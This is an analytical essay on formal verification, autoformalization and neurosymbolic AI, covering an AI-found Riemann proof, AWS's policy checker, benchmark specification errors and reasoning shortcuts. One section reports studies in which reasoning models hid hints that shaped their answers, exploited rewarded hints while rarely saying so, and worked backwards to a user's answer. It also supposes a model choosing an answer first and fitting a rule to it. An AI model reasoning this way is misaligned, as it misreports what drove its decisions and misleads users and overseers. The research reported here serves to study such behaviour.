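Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that he did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of Montreal thinks an intelligible account should have come first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Frank Calegari of Chicago defends Alpöge with Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In Calegari's view, Alpöge found the volume with the proof and never claimed to have written it in the usual sense. Terence Tao is more pessimistic about what the achievement has taught anyone. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he compares it to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves a barren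 landscape.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the theorem is true, but they still want an explanation. James Maynard of Oxford, who is 98 or 99% sure of the proof, says that mathematicians "really wanted to know why it was true".

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft of a second proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it when Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* appeared. Masullo can presumably explain what he was trying to do at each point, but other mathematicians won't know whether his proof works until they have finished reading it. They know the Lean proof works, but they don't have that kind of explanation for it.

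### Two warnings from 1979

Philosophers and computer scientists worried about this long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, but could not contain any of them. A computer did much of the checking, which was too long for anyone to repeat by hand.

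Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and verify them from start to finish. The four-colour proof isn't, so belief in the theorem rests partly on an empirical claim about how reliable computers are. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians whose brilliant colleague Simon proves so many results that they come to accept "Simon says" as a justification, even when his proofs are too long for them to read. He thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form and is respectable only because people have independent grounds to trust computers.

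The Riemann proof is much more reliable than the four-colour proof was, because several independent kernels have checked every step. But at first it was less well understood. Appel and Haken could explain their whole strategy and why a finite list of cases was enough, and they left only the cases to the machine. Three days after the Riemann proof was announced, Maier wrote that nobody could explain the argument from end to end.

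Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the idea that formal proofs could make software trustworthy. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, found simpler versions and used the result elsewhere, not because someone has derived it step by step from axioms. They argued that nobody does this with proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They pictured a programmer who comes back after several hours to find a huge printout and the word "VERIFIED", and they doubted that it should give him much confidence.

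Events have not been kind to the part about confidence. Specialists accepted a proof that none of them had read, and they did so within a day. There was a social process, but it was about other things: people read the definition of the hypothesis, compiled the library on their own machines and compared the output of different checkers. On the other hand, the three were right that a formal proof by itself communicates very little. The activities they list, such as explaining, simplifying and generalising, began only after the certificate, and they are what is now making the proof intelligible. (On 29 November an organisation called Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further zeta functions, though its proof assumes three outside results as axioms and still awaits full independent confirmation.)

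### When a solver computes the answer

Engineers can make the first premise true, that the symbolic output determines the answer, by how they connect the components. But when a language model "thinks step by step" in ordinary prose, nothing forces its answer to follow from the steps. The model may even have computed its answer before writing them.

Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed a simple remedy. A language model first translates the question into a program, with comments in English. A separate solver then runs the program, and whatever it returns is the answer. Take the question "A library has 120 books, lends out 45 and gets 12 back. How many does it have?" The model would write something like this:

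```
books = 120
lent = 45
returned = 12
answer = books - lent + returned
```

The Python interpreter runs these lines and returns 87. If someone changes 45 to 50, it returns 82, so the program is a true account of where the answer came from. The team used the same method with a logic engine for questions about family relations and with a planner for robot tasks. The method was also more accurate than ordinary step-by-step prose on nine of ten sets of problems. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but many hybrid systems still use this basic design.

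Lyu and colleagues call only the second stage, from program to answer, faithful by construction. Nobody can see how the model came to write the program. It could have guessed 87 and then written lines that lead there. In an extreme case, the program could be a single line, "answer = 87", and the interpreter would run it without error. The first premise would still be true, because the program determines the answer, but the program would not be the system's reasoning.

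### Whether models disclose what moved them

There is direct evidence that language models leave out things that influenced their answers, at least when they reason in prose. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

The team gave each model multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with one of six kinds of hint about the answer. One kind was a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, another was the answer placed in what looked like a file's metadata, and a third was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The team then selected the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. In those cases the hint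 very probably changed the answer, so a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

In these cases, the hint appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought on average, and in 39% of R1's. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, which doesn't fit the idea that the models left it out just to keep their reasoning short.

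In a further experiment, the team trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and training rewarded that answer. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings its output mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, describes a related case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer. The researchers asked the model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. Their analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had used the user's answer to choose that value. The multiplication was correct, so a checker that tested only that step would have accepted it.

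The models in these experiments are now well over a year old, and rates for current models may be very different. A more important limit is that a model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model could only use a hint by working through a calculation, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. Written reasoning seems to be much more revealing when the model can't do the task without it.

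This suggests that hybrid systems are most at risk when the model can predict what the solver will return. A model that translates a timetable problem with thousands of constraints usually can't, so it has little chance to fit the constraints to a particular answer. In the kettle example, any competent model can immediately work out that counting from the order date means no refund and that counting from delivery, which gives 28 days, means a refund. It could easily choose an answer first and then pick the rule that produces it.

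One could test for this by adapting Anthropic's design. The model would translate the same case twice, the second time with an added remark that should make no difference, such as a manager's note that refunds are over budget this month. If the rule changes from "delivery date" to "order date", the remark influenced the translation, even though it appears nowhere in the program.

### Why a valid proof needs no history

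A mathematician might reply that it doesn't matter how the system arrived at a proof. Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess gave him formulas in dreams, and his colleagues judged the formulas by whether anyone could prove them. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how somebody came to an idea, from the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. A valid proof is part of the case for accepting an idea, so it doesn't have to describe accurately how somebody came to it.

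This reply is completely convincing when the question is whether a theorem is true. If Claude had found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by guessing, or had written it backwards from the conclusion, the hypothesis would still be true. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, so nothing Claude considered and left out could make the theorem false.

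Even in mathematics, though, a proof is harder to learn from without the history of how it was found. An author who has spent months on a problem knows which approaches failed and which steps matter, and some of this ends up in the paper. Tao calls such surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, according to Superinteressante. A bare Lean file has hardly any of it, although the theorem is just as certain.

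The reply fails when the system has to make a choice that the rules leave open. The shop's policy doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, so "refund" and "no refund" both have valid derivations. The customer wants to know why the system used one and not the other, but neither derivation shows this, because each starts after that choice.

It also fails when facts outside the derivation could change the right decision. Suppose the kettle arrived broken, the shop refunds broken goods at any time, and the model left out the damage. The solver's conclusion still follows from its input, but the decision is wrong. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where facts left out of a valid proof can't overturn its conclusion.

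Motives are the hardest case. If the model reads the policy strictly for customers who write rude messages and generously for everyone else, every decision can still have a valid derivation from a defensible reading. An auditor who checked the decisions one at a time would find nothing wrong. To find the pattern, she would have to compare decisions, for instance by submitting the same kettle case twice, once with a polite message and once with a rude one.

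## Specifications translated from natural language

In the kettle example, the language model had to turn the shop's written returns policy into formal rules before the solver could run. This step is called autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural language into formal statements, usually by a language model. The translation has statement fidelity if it means the same thing as the original.

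No proof can fully establish statement fidelity, which means that a formula matches the meaning of the English sentence it was translated from. A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent because both have exact definitions, but an English sentence has no exact definition to reason from. Someone could write the sentence's meaning as a second formula and prove that the first one matches it, but they would still have to judge whether the second formula captures the sentence.

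### One sentence, two proofs

Suppose the shop's policy includes the sentence "Returns are accepted if the item is unused or defective and there is a receipt." Let U stand for "unused", D for "defective", R for "there is a receipt" and A for "the shop accepts the return". The sentence has a strict reading and a lenient one (∨ means "or", and ↔ means "exactly when"):

- Strict: A ↔ (U ∨ D) ∧ R
- Lenient: A ↔ U ∨ (D ∧ R)

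The strict reading requires a receipt for every return, while the lenient reading requires one only for defective items. If a customer brings back an unused kettle without a receipt, U is true and R is false. A solver can then prove from the strict formula that the shop refuses the return, and from the lenient formula that the shop accepts it. Both proofs are valid, so a proof checker would pass either.

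Both formulas also translate "if" as "exactly when". Taken literally, the sentence gives a condition under which the shop accepts returns but leaves open what happens otherwise. With that literal "if", the solver couldn't prove anything about the kettle from the strict formula. Most people would read a policy like this as "exactly when", but the translator has to add that.

A translation can also be accurate but incomplete. As the earlier sorting example showed, a specification that requires only a sorted output accepts a program that always returns an empty list. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules that program out, but not one that returns a list of zeros. Also requiring the same set of values still allows a program to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. People want the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing as often as before. For a list of numbers,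 "sorted" and "a rearrangement of the input" together allow exactly one output. Few specifications are this complete, and even these two conditions don't determine which of two Smiths comes first in a list of customers sorted by surname.

### Checking a chatbot against a company's policy

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a customer's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the research behind it.

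The service first uses a language model to split the policy document into passages and translate each into formal rules, along with a list of variables, each described in plain English. The customer can then inspect, test and correct the rules. Later, when the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the three translations, and by default all three have to agree before the service gives a verdict on the answer. The solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules ("valid"), contradicts them ("invalid"), or is compatible with them but doesn't follow from them ("satisfiable").

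The paper's main example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but only 25% if they pay partly with credits, and any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy $1 credits for 60 cents each, in blocks of five, and use them to pay up to half of the fee. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough for a low-season visit.

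This is right without credits, because $37.50 less 40% is $22.50, the processing fee makes it $32.50, and the tax makes it $35.75. With credits the fee is higher, at $38.125, but 15 credits cost $9. The remaining $23.125 in cash brings the expense to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so the senior can get in. The solver finds this case and reports that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly judged the answer valid.

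The solver's arithmetic is correct, but this verdict depends on what "the final expense" means. An and colleagues take it to mean what the visitor actually spends, including the cheap credits. If the park taxes the full fee of $38.125 instead, the total is about $35.94 and the chatbot is right.

### What the 99% figure measures

When the service became generally available in August 2025, AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and "provable assurance" (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). It repeated the accuracy figure the following June (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026). Neither announcement names a dataset or a metric. The figure probably comes from the research paper, which reports 99.4% "soundness". In that paper, soundness means the share of all decisions that are not wrong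 approvals, which is very different from the soundness of a proof method.

The team tested the service on questions about 59 documents, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. They made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition or reversing a claim. There were 563 test cases, and the service judged each three times:

| | Service says "valid" | Any other result |
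|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer is not valid | 10 | 548 |

The 99.4% figure comes from ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. But the service approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It also approved only 15% of the valid answers. The team acknowledges that the measure rewards abstention. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. They argue that a bank or an airline cares most about how often a customer gets a false assurance, and that the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a member of staff. The measure is reasonable for those businesses, but "99% accuracy" is a poor description of it. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were right, which was about 42% for this service.

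The same test suggests that translation, rather than logic, limits the system. With one translation instead of three, the service made 27 wrong approvals and 317 right ones. A panel of three language models that read the document and voted had nearly the same ratio, with 30 wrong and 366 right. Most of the improvement over the panel came from requiring three translations to agree. The team also warns that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

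AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* tells customers to review the extracted rules along with a generated "fidelity report", which links each rule to a passage in the source. It also warns that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. If a school's policy has no variable for whether a doctor's note is genuine, the service might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note".

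Human review seems to help. For an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of corrections raised the share of valid answers that the service approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The study had only 62 test cases, however, and the reviewers had seen about two-thirds of them while correcting the rules. They also found questions that only the airline could answer, such as whether the refund for delays of at least five hours is available to passengers who took the delayed flight.

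### Checking a chain of reasoning

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Its example is a question about whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023 under a document that grants them to children under 21 who live with a parent.

VeriCoT translates each step of the reasoning into logic and uses a solver to check whether it follows from what the system has already accepted. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, because the solver has no rule connecting birth years with ages. A language model then proposes the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth. Once this premise is also translated into logic, the step follows. If the system can't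 find a suitable premise, it marks the step as ungrounded. It can also mark a step as contradictory or untranslatable. A second language model can check whether each premise comes from the document or is acceptable common sense.

The example contains a small error that shows how easy it is to misjudge a formula. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction with the premise about ages. However, the premise only implies that Charlie is at most 18, which is compatible with his being at most 15. The solver would find that the step doesn't follow, but it would find a contradiction only if the system also had a lower limit, such as that somebody born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

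The team tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. In a set of logic puzzles, the reasoning passed every check for 45.2% of questions, and the final answer was right for 94.1% of those, compared with 75.8% of all questions. In biomedicine, 25.3% passed, and 84.3% of those had the right answer, compared with 81.4% overall. In tax law, 15.2% passed, and 87.0% of those had the right answer, compared with 80.0% overall. Passing the check is useful evidence that an answer is right, although in biomedicine it adds only about three percentage points. These figures measure whether the answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. The team states that VeriCoT can prove that the formalized steps follow from the premises it found, but cannot guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct.

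### Separating guarantees from measurements

Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Forethought*, make this distinction explicitly for a system that helps a language model use software tools. Forethought breaks a task into small operations, some of them ordinary code and others small language models, and each has a contract that its output must satisfy.

In one example, a user has moved a report into an archive folder and asks the system to search the report for mentions of revenue. One small model splits this into two tasks, opening the folder and searching the file. Another marks the search as dependent on opening the folder, and ordinary code puts the tasks in order. A third model picks the command for each task, and code fills in the folder and file names from a stored record. The system runs a command only when every required value is present.

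By design, Forethought never issues a command with a missing value, never runs a task before the tasks it was declared to depend on, and always stops. Nobody has proved that the two tasks cover what the user asked for, that the declared dependency is right, or that the chosen command is suitable. Developers measure these properties on test examples, and the contracts catch only some of the errors. If a small model declared the dependency backwards, the sorting code would still sort correctly and put the search first.

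Bhat and colleagues define "verification" as "contract checking plus empirical validation, not end-to-end formal correctness". The contracts are still useful in practice, since most of the system's gains over the plain language model disappeared when the team removed them and the code that enforces them. AWS's phrase "provable assurance" would be much clearer if AWS also said what is proved and what is measured.

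### How often specifications are wrong

Some benchmarks for program verification supply the specification and test only whether a model can write code and prove that the code meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models this way in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Of 157 problems, 87.3% were solved by at least one model in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 46.8% in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. These results are a year old and don't show whether a model can write the right specification.

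Two benchmarks in Lean include the step of translating natural language into a specification. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) judges a model's specification partly by trying to prove that it agrees with a reference and, where that fails, by running tests. *CLEVER* (Thakur et al., 2025), which has 161 small programming problems, is stricter. The model reads an English description, writes a specification and has to prove that it is equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. The model then has to write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference. In the original tests, no method completed the whole sequence for more than one problem.

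Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5). The best result rose from 1 to 59 of the 161 problems. But the team concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of the team's findings. Two of the problems can't be solved because they depend on open conjectures, including the Collatz conjecture.

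In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the writers made mistakes in using Lean. The most common is writing "and" where "if ... then" was needed. Suppose a specification should require every number in a list to be positive. The right form is "for every position i, if i is in the list, the number at i is positive". With "and", it becomes "for every position i, i is in the list and the number at i is positive". No program can satisfy this, because every finite list lacks some positions. A list of five numbers, for example, has no position 1,000,000. In another 21 references, the writers misinterpreted the English description.

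A program can sometimes be proved correct against a faulty specification. Claude proved programs correct against the reference specifications for 104 problems, but 34 of those specifications were faulty. These 34 proofs, about a third of the total, are valid, but they don't show that the programs do what people want. Some of the programs may do so anyway, since a correct program can also satisfy a specification that is too weak.

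The equivalence test also has a loophole. It requires a proof that a program satisfies the model's specification exactly when it satisfies the reference specification. If no program can satisfy either one, they are trivially equivalent, even if they have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences this way on faulty problems.

Claude's specifications did much better than the references. Across several attempts, it produced an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the problems. This doesn't establish that models write better specifications than people do, because the agents themselves judged which were valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. Still, models and people tend to make different mistakes. The faults in Claude's specifications were mostly missing constraints, which Lean can't detect because a specification without them is still well-formed Lean.

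For 13 more problems, the reference was sound, but the models' specifications followed another defensible reading of the English. Many such disagreements concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covers. A single reference can't measure fidelity well in these cases because there is more than one right answer.

### Ways to catch a bad translation

A mistranslated formula can still produce the expected solver result, so checking that result isn't enough to verify the translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a translation reverses a "greater than" sign, and the solver reports that the constraints are satisfiable, as it does for the correct version.

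They compared methods for detecting such errors by the probability that each method scores a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The solver's verdict alone scores 0.5 because the test includes only wrong translations that get the same verdict as the correct ones. Translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original scored only 0.578, on a separate set of examples. Checking whether five attempts agreed scored 0.863, and a language model trained for the task scored 0.961. However, translations counted as correct if they were equivalent to a reference formula, and the CLEVER audit shows how unreliable references can be.

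The returns policy suggests one reason why translating back works so poorly. Someone asked to put (U ∨ D) ∧ R into natural English might well write "if the item is unused or defective and there is a receipt", and might write the same for U ∨ (D ∧ R). Because that sentence is ambiguous, either formula seems to match the policy when translated back. AWS partly avoids this by using fixed templates to turn rules into stiff, structured English instead of asking a language model to paraphrase them.

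Comparing independent translations is better, but translators can share a mistake. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows four programs that language models wrote for a question comparing Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar, apparently about how many people are related to each. The programs use different names and numbers, but they agree on the answer because all four include the assumption that the number for Genghis Khan is larger. A solver that finds such constraints satisfiable has shown only that one number can be larger than another.

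Disagreement between translations can be more useful than agreement. A solver can calculate exactly where two formulas differ. The strict and lenient versions of the returns policy, for example, give different answers only for unused items without a receipt. A manager can then say whether the shop takes back an unused kettle without a receipt, even if she knows no logic and couldn't judge whether a formula captures the policy.

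Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, build a method on this idea. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver arranges them from strictest to most lenient. To find a rule that is safe to enforce, the method starts with a strict candidate that satisfies the original sentence. It moves to a more lenient one only if a language model judges that the extra cases it allows also fit the sentence. If the model wrongly rejects a move, the rule is stricter than necessary. Only a wrong acceptance, at the start or during a move, can let a violation through.

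In 20 cloud security cases that experts judged, this method never chose an unsafe formula, while taking the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in five. Without the ordering, the same language model made five unsafe choices and rejected every candidate in six cases. Zero failures in 20 cases is still compatible with a true failure rate above 10%. Among 152 further statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, and they may have missed others because they inspected only the suspicious ones.

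Another approach, used in *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, is to have a language model generate specific cases and a solver check the formula against them. This catches many errors, but only when the cases include one that exposes the error. The three facts in the returns policy can combine in eight ways, and the strict and lenient formulas agree on six of them, so testing only those six won't reveal the ambiguity. If the same model writes the formula and the cases, both may also contain the same misreading of the policy.

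A search for trivial solutions, such as a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, would have caught the flaw in the sorting specification. Checking that some program can satisfy the specification would expose the mistake with "and" and the empty equivalences in CLEVER. Neither check detects a specification that is demanding and satisfiable but describes the wrong behavior. Sosso and colleagues report that earlier work, which tested CLEVER's specifications on many generated inputs, flagged only 18 of the 161 as defective.

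This leaves human review. Caroline Nihill's IT Brew article *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations* quotes Byron Cook, who leads the group, as saying, "It's still humans making decisions about what should be true and not true". Only the shop can decide what its returns policy should be. But people overlook things, especially in long documents, and very few reviewers would stay equally careful through more than a thousand rules. An and colleagues' system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document.

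### Whether verification only moves the problem

One might object that this leads to a regress. If checking a program requires a specification, then checking that specification seems to require another one, and so on, so formal verification would only move the problem from the program to the specification.

It does move the problem, but often makes it much easier to solve. In the end a person must read a statement and judge that it matches what they want, but that statement can be far shorter than the program or proof they would otherwise have to check. To trust a verified sorting program, a person needs to read only the two conditions on its output, however long and complex the program is. Likewise, with the comparator's help, a reader of the Fermat proof needs only its one-line statement and the definitions it depends on.

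CLEVER shows that even a short statement can be wrong. Its problems are small, but people wrote faulty specifications for about half of them. The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is much more trustworthy, because it has been public in Mathlib since at least 2025 and experts have vetted it. Experts usually haven't vetted a new specification for one company's software.

A long company policy can't be condensed into one line, either. Acar and Goldweber accept that every method has to trust some judgement that a formula captures the text. They propose splitting one large judgement into many small ones and making most mistakes harmless. For instance, the shop could ask the manager about unused items without a receipt and, in the meantime, enforce the strict formula, which allows a refund only when both readings do. Some customers might then be refused a refund they were due, so the strict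 formula is the safe choice only if the shop most wants to avoid paying refunds it doesn't owe.

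## Specifications stated in learned concepts

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts did. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what they need to show. He suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody still believes that it understands anything.

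The self-driving car has this problem with the word "pedestrian", because a trained network determines when that symbol is true. After McDermott's renaming, the proof about the stopping rule shows only that the car brakes whenever G0034 or G0035 is true, and it would be just as valid if G0034 responded to lamp posts.

Developers of many hybrid systems train the network only on the final decision, without labels for concepts such as "pedestrian", because recordings of when drivers braked are much easier to collect than images with every pedestrian marked. They hope that the rule linking the concepts to the decision will be enough to make the network learn the intended meaning of each symbol.

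### Right answers from wrong symbols

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out when this hope fails. Let g be the true state of the concepts in a scene, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let β be the rule that turns a state into a decision. If the network always reports the same state for the same true state, its behaviour amounts to a map α from true states to reported ones. The intended map reports every state as it is. A reasoning shortcut is any other map for which

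β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every state g in the training data. The network misreports at least one state, but the rule still produces the right answer on every training example.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a later overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives a small example with handwritten digits. The training set contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding two more examples removes every shortcut. To get 5 + 5 = 10 right, the network must read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. To get 5 + 3 = 8 right, it must then read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

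With even weaker supervision, the network may be able to satisfy the specification without using the images at all. Marra and colleagues describe a version of the task with three images, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that labels every image as 0 meets this requirement.

### Twenty-seven maps for the car

More data solves the digit problem but can't solve the car problem. The car example has four possible states: neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. There are 4⁴ = 256 maps from the true state to the state the network outputs. "Go" is right only for "neither", so a map that always gives the right decision must map "neither" to itself. The other three states all mean "stop", so each can map to any of the three. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

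All 27 give the right decision in every possible scene, so no driving data can distinguish between them, however complete and accurate. The proof about the stopping rule also holds for all 27. One of the shortcuts swaps the two symbols. Another reports "red light, no pedestrian" whenever there is any reason to stop.

The number 27 measures how much the training leaves open. It isn't a probability, and a network may still happen to learn the intended map. The count grows very quickly because M states that share an answer contribute a factor of M^M. Suppose the car also has a "green light" symbol and may go only if that is true and the other two are false. Seven of the eight states then mean "stop", and the count is 7⁷ = 823,543.

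Gaps in the training data allow more maps. If the original training set never showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the network could classify that state as any of the four, and the number of maps would rise from 27 to 36. Under nine of these, the network classifies the state as "neither", so the car would drive on.

If each symbol depends only on its own concept, "pedestrian" can't change with the traffic light and "red light" can't change with the presence of people. When neither a pedestrian nor a red light is present, both symbols must be false, or the car would stop unnecessarily. When only a pedestrian is present, "red light" is still false, so "pedestrian" must be true for the car to stop. The same argument applies when only a red light is present, so the intended map is the only one that remains.

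This is a very strong result, but it requires each symbol to depend on its own concept. If the designers ensure only that each symbol depends on one concept, without fixing which, the swapped map fits too. To fix which concept a symbol depends on, they have to show the "pedestrian" network the part of the image where the pedestrian is. Marconato and colleagues note that for driving scenes this requires either hand-drawn boxes, which are seldom available, or boxes from another detection network, which makes its own mistakes. A reliable pedestrian detector would also largely remove the need to learn "pedestrian" from braking data.

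### When an ambulance reuses the symbols

If only the decision matters and the rule never changes, a shortcut doesn't harm the car's driving. But it makes the log unreliable, because the log may list "red light" as the reason for stopping when the actual reason was a child crossing the road.

The symbols become dangerous when somebody reuses them under a different rule. In the 2023 paper's example, the car's network is put into an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The emergency rule is "stop if 'pedestrian' is true", and it is quick to prove that the software obeys it. But if the network labels every reason to stop as a red light, the ambulance will obey the rule and still drive at people.

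All 27 maps had a perfect record in the car, but 15 of them make the ambulance drive on in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian. The ambulance is safe only if the network reports "pedestrian" as true in both states that include a pedestrian. Two of the three stop states have that symbol true, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 maps are safe. Only 4 of those 12 also let the ambulance pass a red light on an empty road.

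### What the experiments found

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of hybrid system: DeepProbLog, the language behind the earlier digit-adding exercise; the semantic loss, which penalises the network in training for violating the rules; and logic tensor networks, which use a logic with degrees of truth. On digit addition with all 100 pairs in the training data, between 83% and 100% of the trained models learned a shortcut when one network read both digits together, but none did when the network read each digit separately. In the separate case, the doubles (0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on) all have different sums, so they determine how the network must read each digit.

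The team then made the task harder by training on only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The table gives F1 scores for the final answers and for the concepts behind them. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, here from 0 to 100.

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, 16 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
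| Sums, 16 pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums, 16 pairs | Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Sums only, 3 pairs | Semantic loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Sums and products, 3 pairs | Semantic loss | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving scenes with concept labels | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The network read each digit separately in all the digit tasks here, but this wasn't enough to make it name the digits correctly. The concept scores are very low. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten, so a score near zero means the network distinguishes the digits well but consistently gives them the wrong names.

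The driving results are harder to interpret. They come from BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. But a network trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3 on concepts, and many of the labels relevant to left turns were wrong. Some of the remaining errors therefore come from ordinary difficulties with images and labels rather than from shortcuts.

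These experiments are three years old and used small networks, but the problem remains. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (October 2026) starts from the observation that systems trained only on final answers can get nearly all of them right by using shortcuts. The overview, revised in August 2026, lists four remedies that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA, including concept labels. None of them prevented all shortcuts there, although concept labels did on the simpler arithmetic and logic tasks the overview covers.

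Developers can look for shortcuts before training. The benchmark suite rsbench (2024) includes a tool, countrss, that turns the rule and the training combinations into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the possible maps. Counting the solutions exactly is usually too slow, so the tool estimates the number. It assumes separate processing because the formula would otherwise be far too large.

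Swapping the meanings of any two symbols to see whether some answer changes is a quick check, but it can miss reasoning shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) constructs a case that passes this check and still has a shortcut, in which several meanings rotate in a longer cycle. The paper treats detecting shortcuts as a constraint problem and checks whether the rules leave exactly one possible mapping.

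### Scores that carry more than their names

Developers train a concept bottleneck model directly on human labels for each concept, such as "pedestrian". A simple final layer, usually a weighted sum, then makes the decision from the concept scores. Training on these labels seems to avoid the risk that a concept will acquire the wrong meaning.

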